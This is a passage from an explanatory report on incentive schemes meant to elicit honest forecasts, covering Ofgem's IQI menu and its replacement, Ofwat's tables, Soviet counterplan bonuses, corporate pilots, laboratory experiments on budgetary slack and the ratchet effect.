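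In every row, the company does best when its forecast equals its spending, which gives it an incentive to be honest. For example, a company that expects to spend 120 loses 7.00 if it forecasts 120 and 7.50 if it forecasts 100 or 140.

The differences along a row are small, however. A company that expects to spend £100 million and forecasts £110 million loses only about £0.12 million. The loss depends on how quickly the incentive rate falls as the forecast rises. Here the rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point for each point on the forecast, and a forecast that is wrong by *d* points costs 0.00125*d*². Ofgem considered an "enhanced" matrix in which the rate would fall four times as fast, from 80 per cent for a forecast of 70 to 20 per cent for a forecast of 130. Under that matrix, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have lost £2 million compared with an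 honest forecast, rather than the £0.3 million it lost under the existing matrix for gas distribution.

The steeper matrix has the same drawback as Chen's menu. A company that forecast 130 would keep only 20 pence of each pound it saved, so it would have little reason to look for savings. Regulators can strengthen a menu's incentive to be honest only by making its rates differ more, which leaves high-cost companies with less reason to economise.

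### Why did Ofgem drop the menu?

More than halfway through RIIO-1, the last round of price controls to use the IQI, Ofgem compared the companies' forecasts with what they then expected to spend. The forecasts were systematically too high, by 1 to 23 per cent depending on the group of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the difference could be real savings made after the forecasts. The figures don't separate those savings from padding, or show how high the forecasts would have been without the IQI.

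In its consultation *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem proposed abolishing the scheme. Its main objection was that the matrix works only if companies cannot influence the regulator's estimate of their costs. Ofgem based its estimate partly on information from the companies, and a company that expected to shift the estimate had a reason to forecast high costs.

The matrix above shows that a company needs only a small influence on Ofgem's estimate to profit from an inflated forecast. Suppose again that a company expects to spend £100 million and forecasts £110 million. If the inflated forecast leads Ofgem to raise its own estimate by £0.25 million, the company recovers its penalty. If Ofgem raises the estimate by £2 million, the company ends up about £0.9 million better off than an honest one. A salesperson under Gonik's plan could also argue for an easier tentative target,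 but that argument is separate from the forecast, whereas under the IQI the forecast was part of the evidence for Ofgem's estimate.

Ofgem also objected that the matrix is based on the assumption that companies care only about their average reward, whereas a cautious company may give up some profit to make an overspend less likely. Ofgem had also seen no evidence that companies paid the employees who produce the forecasts for accurate and ambitious figures. If an engineer loses nothing by padding an estimate, the company's incentive will have little effect on the forecast.

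The scheme was also hard to understand. The rule that gave the company's forecast a one-quarter weight made higher forecasts look profitable, because they raised the allowance. The rest of the matrix was designed to cancel this effect, and Ofgem's slides show that removing the rule and adjusting the upfront payments would have left every final reward unchanged.

Some companies blamed the way Ofgem had run the scheme, saying it might have influenced them more if Ofgem had published the detailed design before they submitted their plans. One company thought the IQI had produced better results than no incentive at all, and wanted a simpler and stronger version. In its final decision of May 2019, also titled *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem replied that earlier publication would not have solved the underlying problems. This seems right about the benchmark, since a company that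 understands the matrix better also knows better what it can gain by shifting Ofgem's estimate. It is less convincing about complexity, because the companies couldn't respond to an incentive they hadn't seen.

### Ofwat's late choice

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, included a menu in its 2014 price review but let companies choose from it only after it had published its final decisions. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus* (2015) argues that this lost the benefit of truth-telling. The regulator's estimates were fixed by then, so nothing a company revealed could improve them. Ofwat had considered taking each company's position on the menu from its business plan, which would have forced companies to commit before they saw the estimates.

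In the final choices, which Ofwat recorded in January 2015, six companies chose a different position from the one their plans implied. Northumbrian Water, for example, moved from 98.3 to 94.0 for its wholesale water business, on a scale where 100 is Ofwat's estimate. A late choice can still give a company a suitable incentive rate, but the lower figure came too late to reduce the allowance or to help Ofwat judge other companies' costs.

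For its 2019 review, Ofwat replaced the menu with a table that rewards low forecasts and has no upfront payment. If Ofwat estimates costs of 100, a company that forecasts 100 keeps half of any saving and bears half of any overspend. A company that forecasts 110 keeps 40 per cent of a saving and bears 60 per cent of an overspend, so it gains 4 if it spends 90 and loses 6 if it spends 110.

This table doesn't reward accuracy, because the lowest forecast in it is at least as good for a company as any other, whatever the company expects to spend. By the figures in Ofgem's slides, a company that expects to spend 120 loses 13 if it says so, and 10 if it forecasts 100 or even 80. One that expects to spend 90 gains 6 by saying so and 6.5 by forecasting 80. A company might still avoid a low forecast because it fears, as Ofgem noted, that the regulator will use it to cut the allowance. The table therefore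 discourages padding, but a planner could not take the resulting figures as predictions.

When the competition authority reviewed the settlement in 2020, one question was whether the table had encouraged companies to ask for less in order to get better rates. Ofwat, the regulator, argued in *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) that there was no evidence of companies cutting their requests beyond what was efficient, though it was defending its own scheme.

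### Checking the forecast instead

Ofgem's replacement for the IQI relies less on what companies choose and more on what Ofgem can verify. Where Ofgem has an independent basis for estimating a cost, such as past spending or the result of a competitive tender, the incentive rate is 50 per cent. Where it has to rely on the company, the rate is 15 per cent. Each company gets a single rate, the average of the two weighted by cost. If Ofgem can verify £500 million of a £1 billion plan, the rate is 32.5 per cent.

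Ofgem reasoned that a company should not profit much from beating an allowance that may have been too generous. Two network companies objected that this weakens the incentive in uncertain areas, where managers might find the largest savings. Both points are sound, and Ofgem accepted weaker effort where it could not check the forecast, much as the firm in Chen's model does in weak territories.

Ofgem also pays companies directly for information, through a separate Business Plan Incentive. Suppose a company knows it can beat one of Ofgem's independent estimates by £10 million, and its incentive rate is 50 per cent. If it hides the saving and underspends later, it keeps £5 million. If it reveals the saving in its plan, Ofgem lowers the allowance but pays the company £5 million at once. Revealing the saving is slightly better for the company, because the money comes sooner and the lower forecast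 can raise its incentive rate.

Costs that Ofgem cannot check against an independent estimate are harder to deal with. If Ofgem finds part of a forecast poorly justified, it removes that part and charges a penalty of 10 per cent of the amount removed. Suppose a company with an incentive rate of 32.5 per cent pads its plan by £20 million. If Ofgem accepts the padding, the company later keeps about £6.5 million, and if Ofgem removes it, the company pays £2 million. Padding is therefore profitable on average unless Ofgem catches it more than about three times in four. This scheme depends on Ofgem detecting padding, whereas the menu it replaced was meant to make honest forecasts more profitable even when the regulator could not detect a lie.

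In that first round, RIIO-2, the Business Plan Incentive cost National Grid Electricity Transmission £64.1 million, while two other companies each earned almost £22 million. When Ofgem consulted on the next round, RIIO-3, some network companies asked it to bring back the IQI. Ofgem kept the Business Plan Incentive in a simpler form and expected the new version to be stronger. *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that six of the eight companies earned rewards. Ofgem allowed 85 per cent of the baseline spending the companies had requested, compared with 84 per cent in RIIO-2. The 15 per cent it disallowed could reflect padded plans or a strict regulator. Later spending will not fully settle which, because a company will spend less than it forecast whether it found real savings or padded its plan.

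## What happened when firms and planners paid people this way?

There is less evidence on target-based bonuses than on Ofgem's menus. IBM used one in Brazil and the Soviet government used one across its industry, but the surviving accounts don't compare people on these plans with similar people on ordinary bonuses. Studies of an American retailer and a European drug company have better data, but neither company used the formula. The retailer paid a bonus for performance against a goal, and the drug company added a small reward for accurate forecasts to its existing sales bonus.

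### IBM in Brazil

The main source on how the IBM plan performed is Jacob Gonik, who designed it. Chen reports Gonik's judgment that the plan worked in Brazil, but gives no figures for forecasts or sales and mentions no comparison group. Business schools nevertheless often teach versions of the story in accounting and marketing courses.

Even if forecasts and sales both improved, the formula may not have been the cause. Sales rise when the economy grows or a new product does well, and forecasts become more accurate when demand is steady. Salespeople who learn that head office has started reading their forecasts may also take more care over them, whatever the pay plan. IBM could have ruled out most of these explanations by introducing the plan in half of its territories, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest.

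BenefitsPRO's *Motivating salespeople* (2017) describes a trial that Doug Chung and Das Narayandas of Harvard ran with the sales force of an Indian manufacturer of durable goods. They compared bonuses for meeting a goal, bonuses that salespeople would lose by missing a goal, and bonuses with no conditions. According to Lab Manager's *What’s the Right Kind of Bonus to Motivate Your Sales Force*, the conditional bonuses raised sales by about 24 per cent and were more than twice as effective as the unconditional ones.

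The trial is a reason for caution about Gonik's verdict, because it shows that people who run a sales force can be wrong about how it responds to pay. The Indian company's managers had predicted that the threat of losing a bonus would work best, but it did no better than an ordinary conditional bonus. The trial did not involve forecasts, so it is not evidence about honesty.

### Did Soviet managers raise their targets?

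Soviet managers were offered a bigger bonus for submitting a *counterplan*, which promised more than the five-year plan required for that year. The number of enterprises that did so fell 19 per cent, from 16,900 in 1975 to 13,700 in 1976, according to Ivan Vladychenko, a secretary of the national trade union council. His 1977 interview with a Soviet economic weekly appears in *Translations on USSR Economic Affairs, No. 784* (1977), a US government collection from the Joint Publications Research Service.

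Vladychenko blamed the incentives, saying that a large share of enterprises had too little reason to commit to high targets. He also mentioned complaints that ministries were slow to review counterplans.

The drop could also reflect a change in the baseline, because 1975 was the last year of one five-year plan and 1976 was the first year of the next. If the new targets were more demanding, fewer managers could honestly promise to beat them. Vladychenko also didn't say how many enterprises there were in total, so 13,700 might have been most of them or a minority. And the Communist Party was campaigning for counterplans, so it's hard to know how many of them resulted from the bonus.

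Official success stories are also hard to interpret. A. S. Suyumbayev, head of government of the Kirgiz republic in Central Asia, reported that most enterprises there with counterplans were fulfilling them. But managers who expected to fall short had little reason to submit one. A Soviet economist pointed out a similar problem with the 1965 reform in a 1967 article that Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reproduces as *Problems of Raising Efficiency*. Profits at participating enterprises rose by almost 25 per cent in 1966, but only the most efficient enterprises had joined by then.

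In Weitzman's model, the manager simply chooses a target. In practice, the ministry had to approve a counterplan and could change the figures to suit the needs of the economy and the available supplies, so the plan was not purely the manager's own forecast. According to Vladychenko, many counterplans before 1977 never got beyond the enterprise, which left it unclear where the extra materials would come from and who would take the extra goods.

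### How planners changed the rates

In January 1977 the planners issued new rules to make counterplans more attractive. Each unit that a counterplan added to the five-year target would now earn twice the ordinary rate, while each unit produced beyond the counterplan would earn at least 30 per cent less than the ordinary rate. A manager who left an achievable unit out of the target would therefore lose at least 1.3 times the ordinary rate, compared with 0.3 times under the smallest margins that the earlier standards allowed.

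The rules were less clear about managers who promised too much. Planners had also doubled the rate at which an enterprise lost its bonus for missing its counterplan while still meeting the five-year target. If that meant twice the ordinary rate, as it could have, β and γ were equal and the formula no longer discouraged exaggeration.

Suppose the ordinary rate is 1,000 roubles per unit, the five-year target is 100 units, and the manager knows the factory will make 110.

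| Counterplan | Added for the higher target | Adjustment for the result | Extra bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 10,000 | +3,500 | 13,500 |
| 110 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 120 | 40,000 | −20,000 | 20,000 |

The manager loses 6,500 roubles by promising five units too few, but nothing by promising ten too many. If output were uncertain, the manager would do best to propose the highest counterplan the ministry would approve. The planners may instead have doubled a shortfall rate that was already 30 per cent above the ordinary one. The fine would then be 2,600 roubles per unit, the counterplan of 120 would earn only 14,000, and an honest counterplan would still earn the most.

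Ministries could soften the penalty further. For 1977, they could let an enterprise that missed its counterplan keep the double rate if the causes were outside its control. They could also lower the target. Suyumbayev complained that when enterprises under the central ministries fell behind, the ministries simply cut their quotas. In 1976 they had reduced the sales plans of four factories in his republic, including an electric motor factory and a light bulb factory. A manager who expects this kind of help risks little by promising too much, even if the official penalty is large.

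### Too many bonuses at once

The formula was also only one of many influences on a manager's pay. Kushnirsky (1982), who worked for almost 14 years at a research institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, describes the system in *Soviet Planning*. Weitzman's model has a single measure of performance, but from 1973 an enterprise's bonus fund depended on the gap between its annual and five-year targets for several measures, including output, profitability, labour productivity and the share of high-quality goods. Planners later added deliveries to the list.

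Some enterprises in the same industry worked under different systems, and the rates for meeting a given target changed substantially over time. Managers could also make up for penalties with money from about 30 special bonus funds for other achievements. In 1979 the planners cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles because of missed deliveries, but this had little effect on deliveries.

Kushnirsky argues that rewarding high targets led only to demands for more resources. A manager who promised 110 units could ask for the materials and workers to make 110. The 1965 reform had introduced a charge on enterprises' capital to discourage waste, but the charge soon lost almost all its importance. In Weitzman's basic model, the target affects only the manager's bonus. If it also affects supplies, a manager may set a high target to get more supplies, and planners can no longer treat the target as an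 honest forecast.

Planners looked for their own ways to judge what factories could do, rather than relying on managers to reveal it. In the late 1960s, before the new bonus formula, Gosplan began looking for an index of how demanding an enterprise's plan was. It continued the work throughout the 1970s and in 1980 issued instructions for calculating the index. Kushnirsky, whose institute did much of the research, thought the index failed and that inspecting factories' capacity had worked better. If the bonus had made managers choose ambitious and honest targets, Gosplan would have had much less need for the index or the inspections.

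In 1979 the government changed the measures again. Almost all the Western specialists reviewed in *The View of Foreign Analysts* (Nazarenko, 2021) judged that reform a failure. The British economist D. A. Dyker argued that enterprises could not count on stable bonus rates for five years while supplies were unreliable and counterplans kept moving the targets. Philip Hanson described a steelworks that reported higher productivity under the new rules, but its ministry fined it for missing its tonnage plan.

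These critics were judging a whole package of changes in an economy with many other faults, so their verdicts are weak evidence about the bonus formula itself. Frequent changes make the formula's effect even harder to isolate. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, notes that the government introduced new reforms every five or six years, a pattern that the economist Gertrude Schroeder called a "treadmill of reforms". The bonus rules changed even more often, in 1971, 1973, 1977 and 1979. The Soviet record is therefore better evidence of how planners treat a bonus formula than of how managers respond to a stable one.

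### An ordinary bonus in 61 stores

Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010), in *An Empirical Examination of Goals and Performance-to-Goal*, studied what happens without a truth-inducing formula. They followed 61 stores of an American retailer over ten quarters, during which the company introduced a performance bonus and let store managers help set their own sales goals. Unlike the Soviet and IBM plans, this bonus did not reward managers for choosing a higher goal, so they had a reason to argue for a low one.

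After the bonus began, goals fell, as theory predicts. They also became better predictors of sales, partly because managers were "meeting but not beating" them. Managers could make a low goal accurate by holding back, like the earlier salesperson who forecasts 80 orders in a strong territory and then works only hard enough to get 80.

The rest of the improvement came from new information in the goals, which is valuable to a company that has to stock its stores. But Anderson and colleagues also found that the previous period's sales helped explain the new goals. The company already had those figures, so some of the information may not have been private knowledge that managers chose to share.

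Goal levels depended on who managed the store, but not on who supervised the manager, which suggests that supervisors did not differ much in how well they resisted low goals. Differences between managers were related to how much they could gain by putting more effort into getting an easy goal.

This evidence is stronger than the IBM story because it covers many stores and separates two reasons why goals became more accurate. But it concerns a single company, and other changes around the time of the new bonus could have affected the goals. The finding also shows why a report of better forecasts in Brazil would not be enough to vindicate Gonik's plan. Forecasts can also become more accurate when salespeople forecast less and sell less, so IBM would have had to rule this out to know whether they had become more honest.

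### Paying for accuracy at a drug company

Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, describes a pilot at PharmaCo, a pseudonym for a large European drug company. Its product managers forecast sales three months ahead, and other departments used the forecasts to plan production and stocks. For four example products, the forecasts were 16.2 per cent too high on average over 48 months.

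Salespeople with quotas tend to forecast too low, but PharmaCo's product managers had the opposite motive. Their bonuses depended partly on revenue and market share, and not at all on the accuracy of their forecasts. A high forecast helped ensure they had plenty of stock to sell. Like the Soviet managers who wanted more materials, they could get resources by promising more.

PharmaCo defined a forecast's accuracy as 100 per cent minus the size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, with a minimum of zero. A forecast of 120 units was 80 per cent accurate if actual sales were 100. In 2009 the average across the company's sales units was 67 per cent for prescription medicines and 58 per cent for consumer products. The staff who had to turn forecasts into orders mostly blamed poor motivation and the wrong incentives, and only 30 per cent blamed a lack of skill.

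PharmaCo announced a pilot in one European country in July 2009 and introduced the new incentives there in January 2010. Forecast accuracy now determined 6 per cent of a product manager's variable pay, which was 12 per cent of salary. The accuracy target was therefore worth about 0.7 per cent of salary, or €430 a year for a manager earning €60,000. Revenue and market share together still determined 38 per cent of variable pay, over six times as much, so managers had little reason to turn away sales just to match a forecast.

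| Measure | Year before announcement | Six-month planning phase | Year after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, prescription medicines | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, consumer products | 55.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Forecasts that were too high, prescription medicines | 58.0% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts that were too high, consumer products | 68.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |

If managers had no tendency to inflate or understate, about half of their forecasts would be too high. Both groups moved closer to that figure, and accuracy rose clearly for consumer products. The gain for prescription medicines was small, but wholesalers had stopped buying them until a government price cut took effect, which shifted demand between May and June and made it hard to forecast. After allowing for differences between products, Scheele estimates that accuracy rose by 7.8 percentage points for consumer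 products and by 2.9 points for prescription medicines, or 3.9 points with May and June left out.

Whether the money caused the improvement is less clear. For consumer products, more than half of the gains in both accuracy and bias appeared in the planning phase, before anyone's pay depended on accuracy. For prescription medicines, the share of forecasts that were too high was lowest in that phase. Scheele warns that the planning phase, which ran from July to December, may differ from the rest of the year for seasonal reasons. PharmaCo also spent those months drawing up a policy that explained why accurate forecasts mattered, which could have improved the forecasts by itself. No similar country received the policy without the bonus, so the pilot can't separate their effects.

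The accuracy measure also complicates the results, because it favours low forecasts. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 80 or 120. A forecast of 80 is 100 per cent accurate half the time and 67 per cent accurate the other half, so it averages 83 per cent. A forecast of 100 averages 79 per cent, and a forecast of 120 averages 75 per cent. Inflated forecasts could therefore have become less common partly because managers adapted to the measure. They can't have adapted very much, since more than half of their forecasts were still too high.

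Forecasts might have improved because managers took more care, as well as because they were more honest. Before the pilot, product managers often left marketing campaigns out of their forecasts, and some skipped the monthly meetings about them. Managers who started including the campaigns would forecast more accurately even if they had never padded their forecasts. The share of forecasts that were too high fell, which suggests that padding declined too, but the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

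The people involved did not think the size of the reward was decisive. The head of supply management in the pilot country said its weight was still too low, but that product managers now cared about their forecasts for the first time. The head of product management for prescription medicines thought the most important factor was that managers had to discuss the results with their boss, since nobody likes to explain a missed target. This seems plausible, given that the whole reward was worth less than three days' pay. Scheele concluded that a single pilot left too many factors uncontrolled, and then tested penalties for forecast errors in the laboratory.

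## What do controlled experiments with people show?

Experimenters can measure what each person is able to produce, so they can tell whether a target is honest or set below what the person can do. They can also assign pay plans at random, which avoids most of the doubts that apply to the IBM and PharmaCo results. Accounting researchers began testing truth-inducing pay this way in the 1980s.

### Honest targets in the laboratory

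In a typical experiment, a participant proposes a target for a simple task, does the task, and receives pay that depends on both the target and the result. Accountants use the term *slack* for the amount by which the target understates what the participant can do. "Slack-inducing" pay is a bonus for each unit above the target, so participants earn the most by proposing the lowest target. "Truth-inducing" pay works like the Soviet formula.

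Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative Budgeting*, compared the two kinds of pay when the superior knew what the subordinate could produce and when only the subordinate knew. When only the subordinate knew, which is the situation truth-inducing pay was designed for, slack was significantly lower under that scheme. When the superior also knew, the pay scheme made no significant difference to slack. The effect on output also depended on what the superior knew, so the experiment gives no single answer to whether honest targets come at the expense of effort.

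The effect of truth-inducing pay also depended on attitudes to risk. In Waller's *Slack in participative budgeting* (1988), switching from slack-inducing to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants. Weitzman's theory partly explains this, since it predicts that risk-averse people will set low targets even under the truth-inducing formula. According to Hartono and Riyanto's *The Effect of Asymmetrical Information and Risk Attitude on Incentive Schemes* (1997), Waller concluded that a firm that misjudges its employees' attitude to risk may get less information from the scheme.

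The theory does not explain why people were as honest as they were without the formula. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) reports that Waller's participants set targets averaging 80 per cent of their estimated performance under slack-inducing pay, although a target of zero would have earned them the most. A cautious person who behaves like this may choose much the same target with or without the formula.

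One possible reason is that participants didn't want to look dishonest. Experimenters counted participants' output in Waller's study, and participants counted one another's in a 1991 study by Chow and colleagues. Stevens therefore used computers to keep output private. Fifty-two accounting students spent five rounds decoding numbers into letters, for $1.35 a round plus 5 cents for each unit above their target. Someone who could produce 20 units would earn $2.35 with a target of zero and $1.55 with a target of 16. In one condition, the person playing the manager received no information about targets or output.

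These students took more slack than participants in the earlier experiments, but still much less than the maximum. They worried less about their reputation when the manager knew less, but their ethical concerns did not weaken. Students who scored higher on ethical responsibility in a questionnaire they answered before setting their targets also took less slack. This is only a correlation, but they could not have adjusted their answers to justify their targets.

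A firm that expects people to lie as much as possible will therefore overestimate how much it can gain from the formula. Simpler remedies may work as well. In the 1991 study, a minimum target based on past performance reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay. But the early experiments lasted only one to three rounds, so participants had little time to learn how the incentives worked.

### Fines for a wrong forecast

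After the PharmaCo pilot, Scheele worked with Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker on a model of how a sales department passes forecasts to an operations department.

1. The salesperson learns the state of the market. Demand will equal that figure plus or minus some luck.
2. The salesperson sends a forecast to the operations manager, who sees nothing else and decides how many units to order.
3. Customers arrive. The salesperson earns a bonus for each unit sold and pays a fine for each unit by which the forecast was too high or too low. The operations manager pays for unsold stock and for unmet demand.

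The salesperson can't sell units that the company hasn't ordered, so they have a reason to inflate the forecast, as PharmaCo's product managers did. The model leaves out effort because it assumes that any selling effort came earlier, so it tests only honesty.

Suppose the bonus is 10 per unit sold, and being one unit short costs the operations manager as much as having one unit left over. If the salesperson adds one unit to an honest forecast and the operations manager orders one more, a customer will want that unit half the time, so the salesperson gains 5 on average. The extra unit also adds to the fine for forecasting too high half the time and reduces the fine for forecasting too low the other half, so its average cost is half the difference between the two fines. An honest forecast is best when that difference is 10, for example when the fine is 12 per unit for forecasting too high and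 2 per unit for forecasting too low. If the fines are equal, a salesperson who cares only about money will always inflate the forecast, though large fines keep the inflation small.

Scheele and colleagues added two psychological factors to this calculation. People may feel a fine more strongly than a bonus of the same size, and they may dislike sending a false forecast even when it costs them nothing. To check the first idea, the researchers asked 48 students to compare two salespeople who had made the same bad forecast. One received a €100 bonus, and the other received a €150 bonus less a €50 fine. Forty students thought the first salesperson would be happier, and one chose the second.

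In the main experiment, 64 students in Cologne played for money with changing partners, half as salespeople and half as operations managers. Demand averaged 100 units. Without fines, forecasts were 41 units too high on average, but they still rose and fell with the market, although standard theory predicts that they would be worthless. The operations managers mostly corrected for the inflation, ordering 39 units less than the forecast on average. Equal fines of 10 reduced the inflation to 4 units, compared with a predicted 20. Fines of 12 and 2 should have produced honest forecasts, but they were 15 units too low.

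The researchers estimated that participants felt a fine, on average, 3.6 times as strongly as an equal bonus, and that each unit of distortion bothered them as much as losing 1.8 units of the experiment's currency. These estimates imply that forecasts are honest when the two fines differ by about 1.8 to 3.8, far less than the 10 that standard theory recommends.

Dislike of lying discourages people from forecasting either above or below what they honestly expect, so a range of fines will work. If this were the only factor, any difference from 6.4 to 13.6 would produce honest forecasts, including the standard 10. But people also give extra weight to fines, which makes the standard penalties too harsh and pushes forecasts below the truth.

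Scheele and colleagues then tried four new pairs of fines on 32 new students. They chose the first two pairs in the table using their own model and the last two using standard theory. The bonus was 10 throughout.

| Fine per unit too high | Fine per unit too low | Error predicted by standard theory | Error predicted by new model | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | +14.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
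| 7 | 5 | +29.0 | 0 | +3.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | −7.8 | −6.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | −11.9 | −8.4 |

This strongly supports the model, because the estimates were made without data from these students or these fines. Each of the two estimates is less certain on its own, because both factors lowered the forecast in most of the original treatments, which made their effects hard to separate. Still, a model with both factors fitted the data better than a model with either one alone.

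Forecasts that are honest on average are also not enough for good planning. In the main experiment, fines of 6 and 4 made forecasts almost exactly right on average, but the operations managers' costs were lower with equal fines of 10, at 267 compared with 285. Costs were 374 without fines, and even a perfectly informed manager would have had costs of about 239 because of chance. The larger fines helped by making forecasts more consistent, since a manager can subtract a steady exaggeration but can't correct errors that vary from one forecast to the next. But large fines are expensive for the firm. If employees feel a €1 fine as a loss of €3.60, the firm has to add €3.60 to their fixed pay to keep them equally satisfied, and it collects only €1 from the fine.

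The extra weight on fines could also distort a target-based bonus. If the manager in the earlier Soviet example felt the deduction for a shortfall 3.6 times as strongly as a bonus, the best target would fall from 100 units to about 83.

### Choosing a walking target

A larger experiment tested a menu of contracts with real effort over time. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, paid adults with diabetes and hypertension to walk more. The trial ran in Coimbatore, India, between 2019 and 2021 with 6,882 participants, according to J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*.

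People who already walk a lot need a higher step target than people who hardly walk. But BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a University of Chicago summary of the research, points out that people may misreport their step counts if their targets depend on those counts.

A menu can solve this by paying more for the harder target. Suppose people can choose between $4 a week for walking 6,000 steps a day and $6 a week for walking 10,000. An active person who already walks 8,000 steps would earn $4 from the easy target without extra effort. If the extra walking for the hard target takes $1 worth of effort, that target leaves $5 and is the better choice. For an inactive person, the easy target might take $1 worth of effort and the hard one $7. That person does best with the easy target, which leaves $3.

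In the trial, the menu increased the effect of the incentives on exercise by 80 per cent compared with a single programme for everyone, at no extra cost. Part of the gain may have come from people trying harder to reach a target they chose themselves. But Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that a menu did about as well as personalising the incentives using a large set of data about each participant, which suggests that much of the benefit came from matching people to suitable targets.

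The trial is better evidence for menus than Ofgem's experience because it had a proper comparison group and measured what people did. But the setting was easier, because a participant's choice did not affect the terms on offer, whereas a network company could gain by influencing Ofgem's cost estimate. The organisers also only needed people to walk more, so they could succeed without accurately predicting how far each person would walk.

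### Exams that ask students how sure they are

University College London (UCL) has used *certainty-based marking*, a scoring rule developed by the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin. Students prepare for an exam, answer the questions and choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer. The marks and ranges in the table come from *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for users of the Moodle teaching software. The middle columns show the average mark for an answer with a 60, 75 or 90 per cent chance of being right, with the best choice in bold.

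| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average at 60% | Average at 75% | Average at 90% | Best when chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.75 | 0.90 | below 67% |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 0.40 | **1.00** | 1.60 | 67–80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.75 | **2.10** | above 80% |

If *p* is the chance of being right, the average mark is *p* at low certainty, 4*p* − 2 at middle certainty and 9*p* − 6 at high certainty. The first two are equal when *p* is two thirds, and the last two when *p* is 80 per cent. The scheme is therefore a proper scoring rule with only three possible reports.

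Students gain by knowing which of their answers are reliable. For example, a student who is certain of half the answers and has a 60 per cent chance of being right on the rest averages 1.8 marks per question by choosing high certainty for the first half and low for the second. The same student would average 1.2 by always choosing high or always choosing middle, and 0.8 by always choosing low. *Confidence Based Marking*, a chapter on the scheme, also notes that it does not favour students who are always confident or always unsure.

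The marks also reward study, but unevenly. Raising the chance of a right answer from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.1 marks, while raising it from 85 to 95 per cent adds 0.9. A student with limited time may therefore do better to learn some topics thoroughly than to half-learn all of them.

By 2006 UCL had used the scheme in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students (Gardner-Medwin, 2006, *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*). The scheme is clearly practical on that scale. Gardner-Medwin also says in the slides *Confidence-Based Marking* that it makes exam results more reliable and valid. That could be true even if students studied no harder, because an answer with a level of certainty contains more information than an answer alone. The exams were not a randomised trial, so they can't show whether the scheme changed how students prepared.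 Students may also care more about passing than about their average mark, so someone who expects to fall just short could have a reason to gamble by claiming high certainty.

The theory predicted the direction of people's responses better than their size. Truth-inducing pay reduced hidden slack, larger fines for high forecasts lowered forecasts, and people walked more for the same money when offered a menu. But people lied much less than they profitably could have, and fines that should have produced honest forecasts produced forecasts that were too low. A firm would therefore do well to test its rates on its own staff first. There is less evidence on effort, since Scheele's experiments left it out and the walking trial did not need accurate forecasts.

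## What happens when today's report sets tomorrow's target?

The designs described so far reward honesty within a single year. But a factory manager usually answers to the same planners year after year, and planners who learn that a factory can make 110 units are unlikely to ask it for 100 again. Managers who expect this have a reason to hide what their factories can do. Economists call it the *ratchet effect* when agents hold back performance or reports now because good results lead to harder targets later.

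### Giving up a bonus to keep an easy target

The Soviet factory again has a tentative target of 100 units, a tentative bonus of 100,000 roubles, and rates of 700, 1,000 and 1,300 roubles per unit. It can make 110 units in each of two years, but each of the last ten takes effort worth 400 roubles. In the second year the planners raise only the tentative target. They might base the new one on the target the manager chose in the first year or on what the factory actually made. The table gives the manager's bonus less the cost of effort, in thousands of roubles, assuming the manager is honest and works hard in the second year.

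| First-year target | First-year output | First year alone | Both years, if planners go by the old target | Both years, if planners go by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | **106** | 202 | 202 |
| 100 | 110 | 103 | **209** | 199 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 206 | **206** |

In the first year, the manager earns the most by setting an honest target. If the planners base next year's target on this year's target, the manager does better by promising 100 units and making 110, which loses 3,000 roubles this year but saves 10,000 next year. If they base it on this year's output, the manager also has to hold back production, which loses 6,000 roubles this year to save the same 10,000 next year.

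Honest reporting breaks down more easily than effort. Leaving a unit out of this year's target costs the manager only 300 roubles, so understating the target pays if each unit promised adds more than 0.3 units to next year's target. Producing one unit less costs 600 roubles, net of the effort saved, so it pays only if each unit produced adds more than 0.6 units to next year's target.

### A tax on the commission

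Weitzman returned to the problem four years after his article on the Soviet bonus, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, an explicit rule turns an enterprise's results into its future targets, so the enterprise weighs the reward for good results now against the more ambitious targets they will bring. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) use a simple version of this setup for salespeople in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*.

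Each period a salesperson earns a commission of β on the difference between sales, *s*, and a goal. Selling *s* units takes effort that costs *s*²/2 + θ*s*, where θ is higher for people who value their leisure more or have difficult customers. Every unit sold now raises the next goal by ρ units, and a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today. An extra sale therefore earns β now and loses βρ next period, which is worth δβρ today. The salesperson keeps selling until the net reward no longer covers the cost of one more unit:

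*s* = β(1 − δρ) − θ.

The ratchet works like a tax on the commission. If the commission is $100, ρ is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, an extra order is worth $46 to the salesperson. If the goal rises by the full amount, it is worth $10. The firm could restore the original incentive by raising the commission from $100 to about $217, but a month of bad luck would cost the salesperson more than twice as much.

Keren, Miller and Thornton found in *The Ratchet* that, under the actual Soviet bonus rules, a manager who maximised bonuses over time would usually, but not always, keep output below the factory's capacity.

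### What can a planner learn without making promises?

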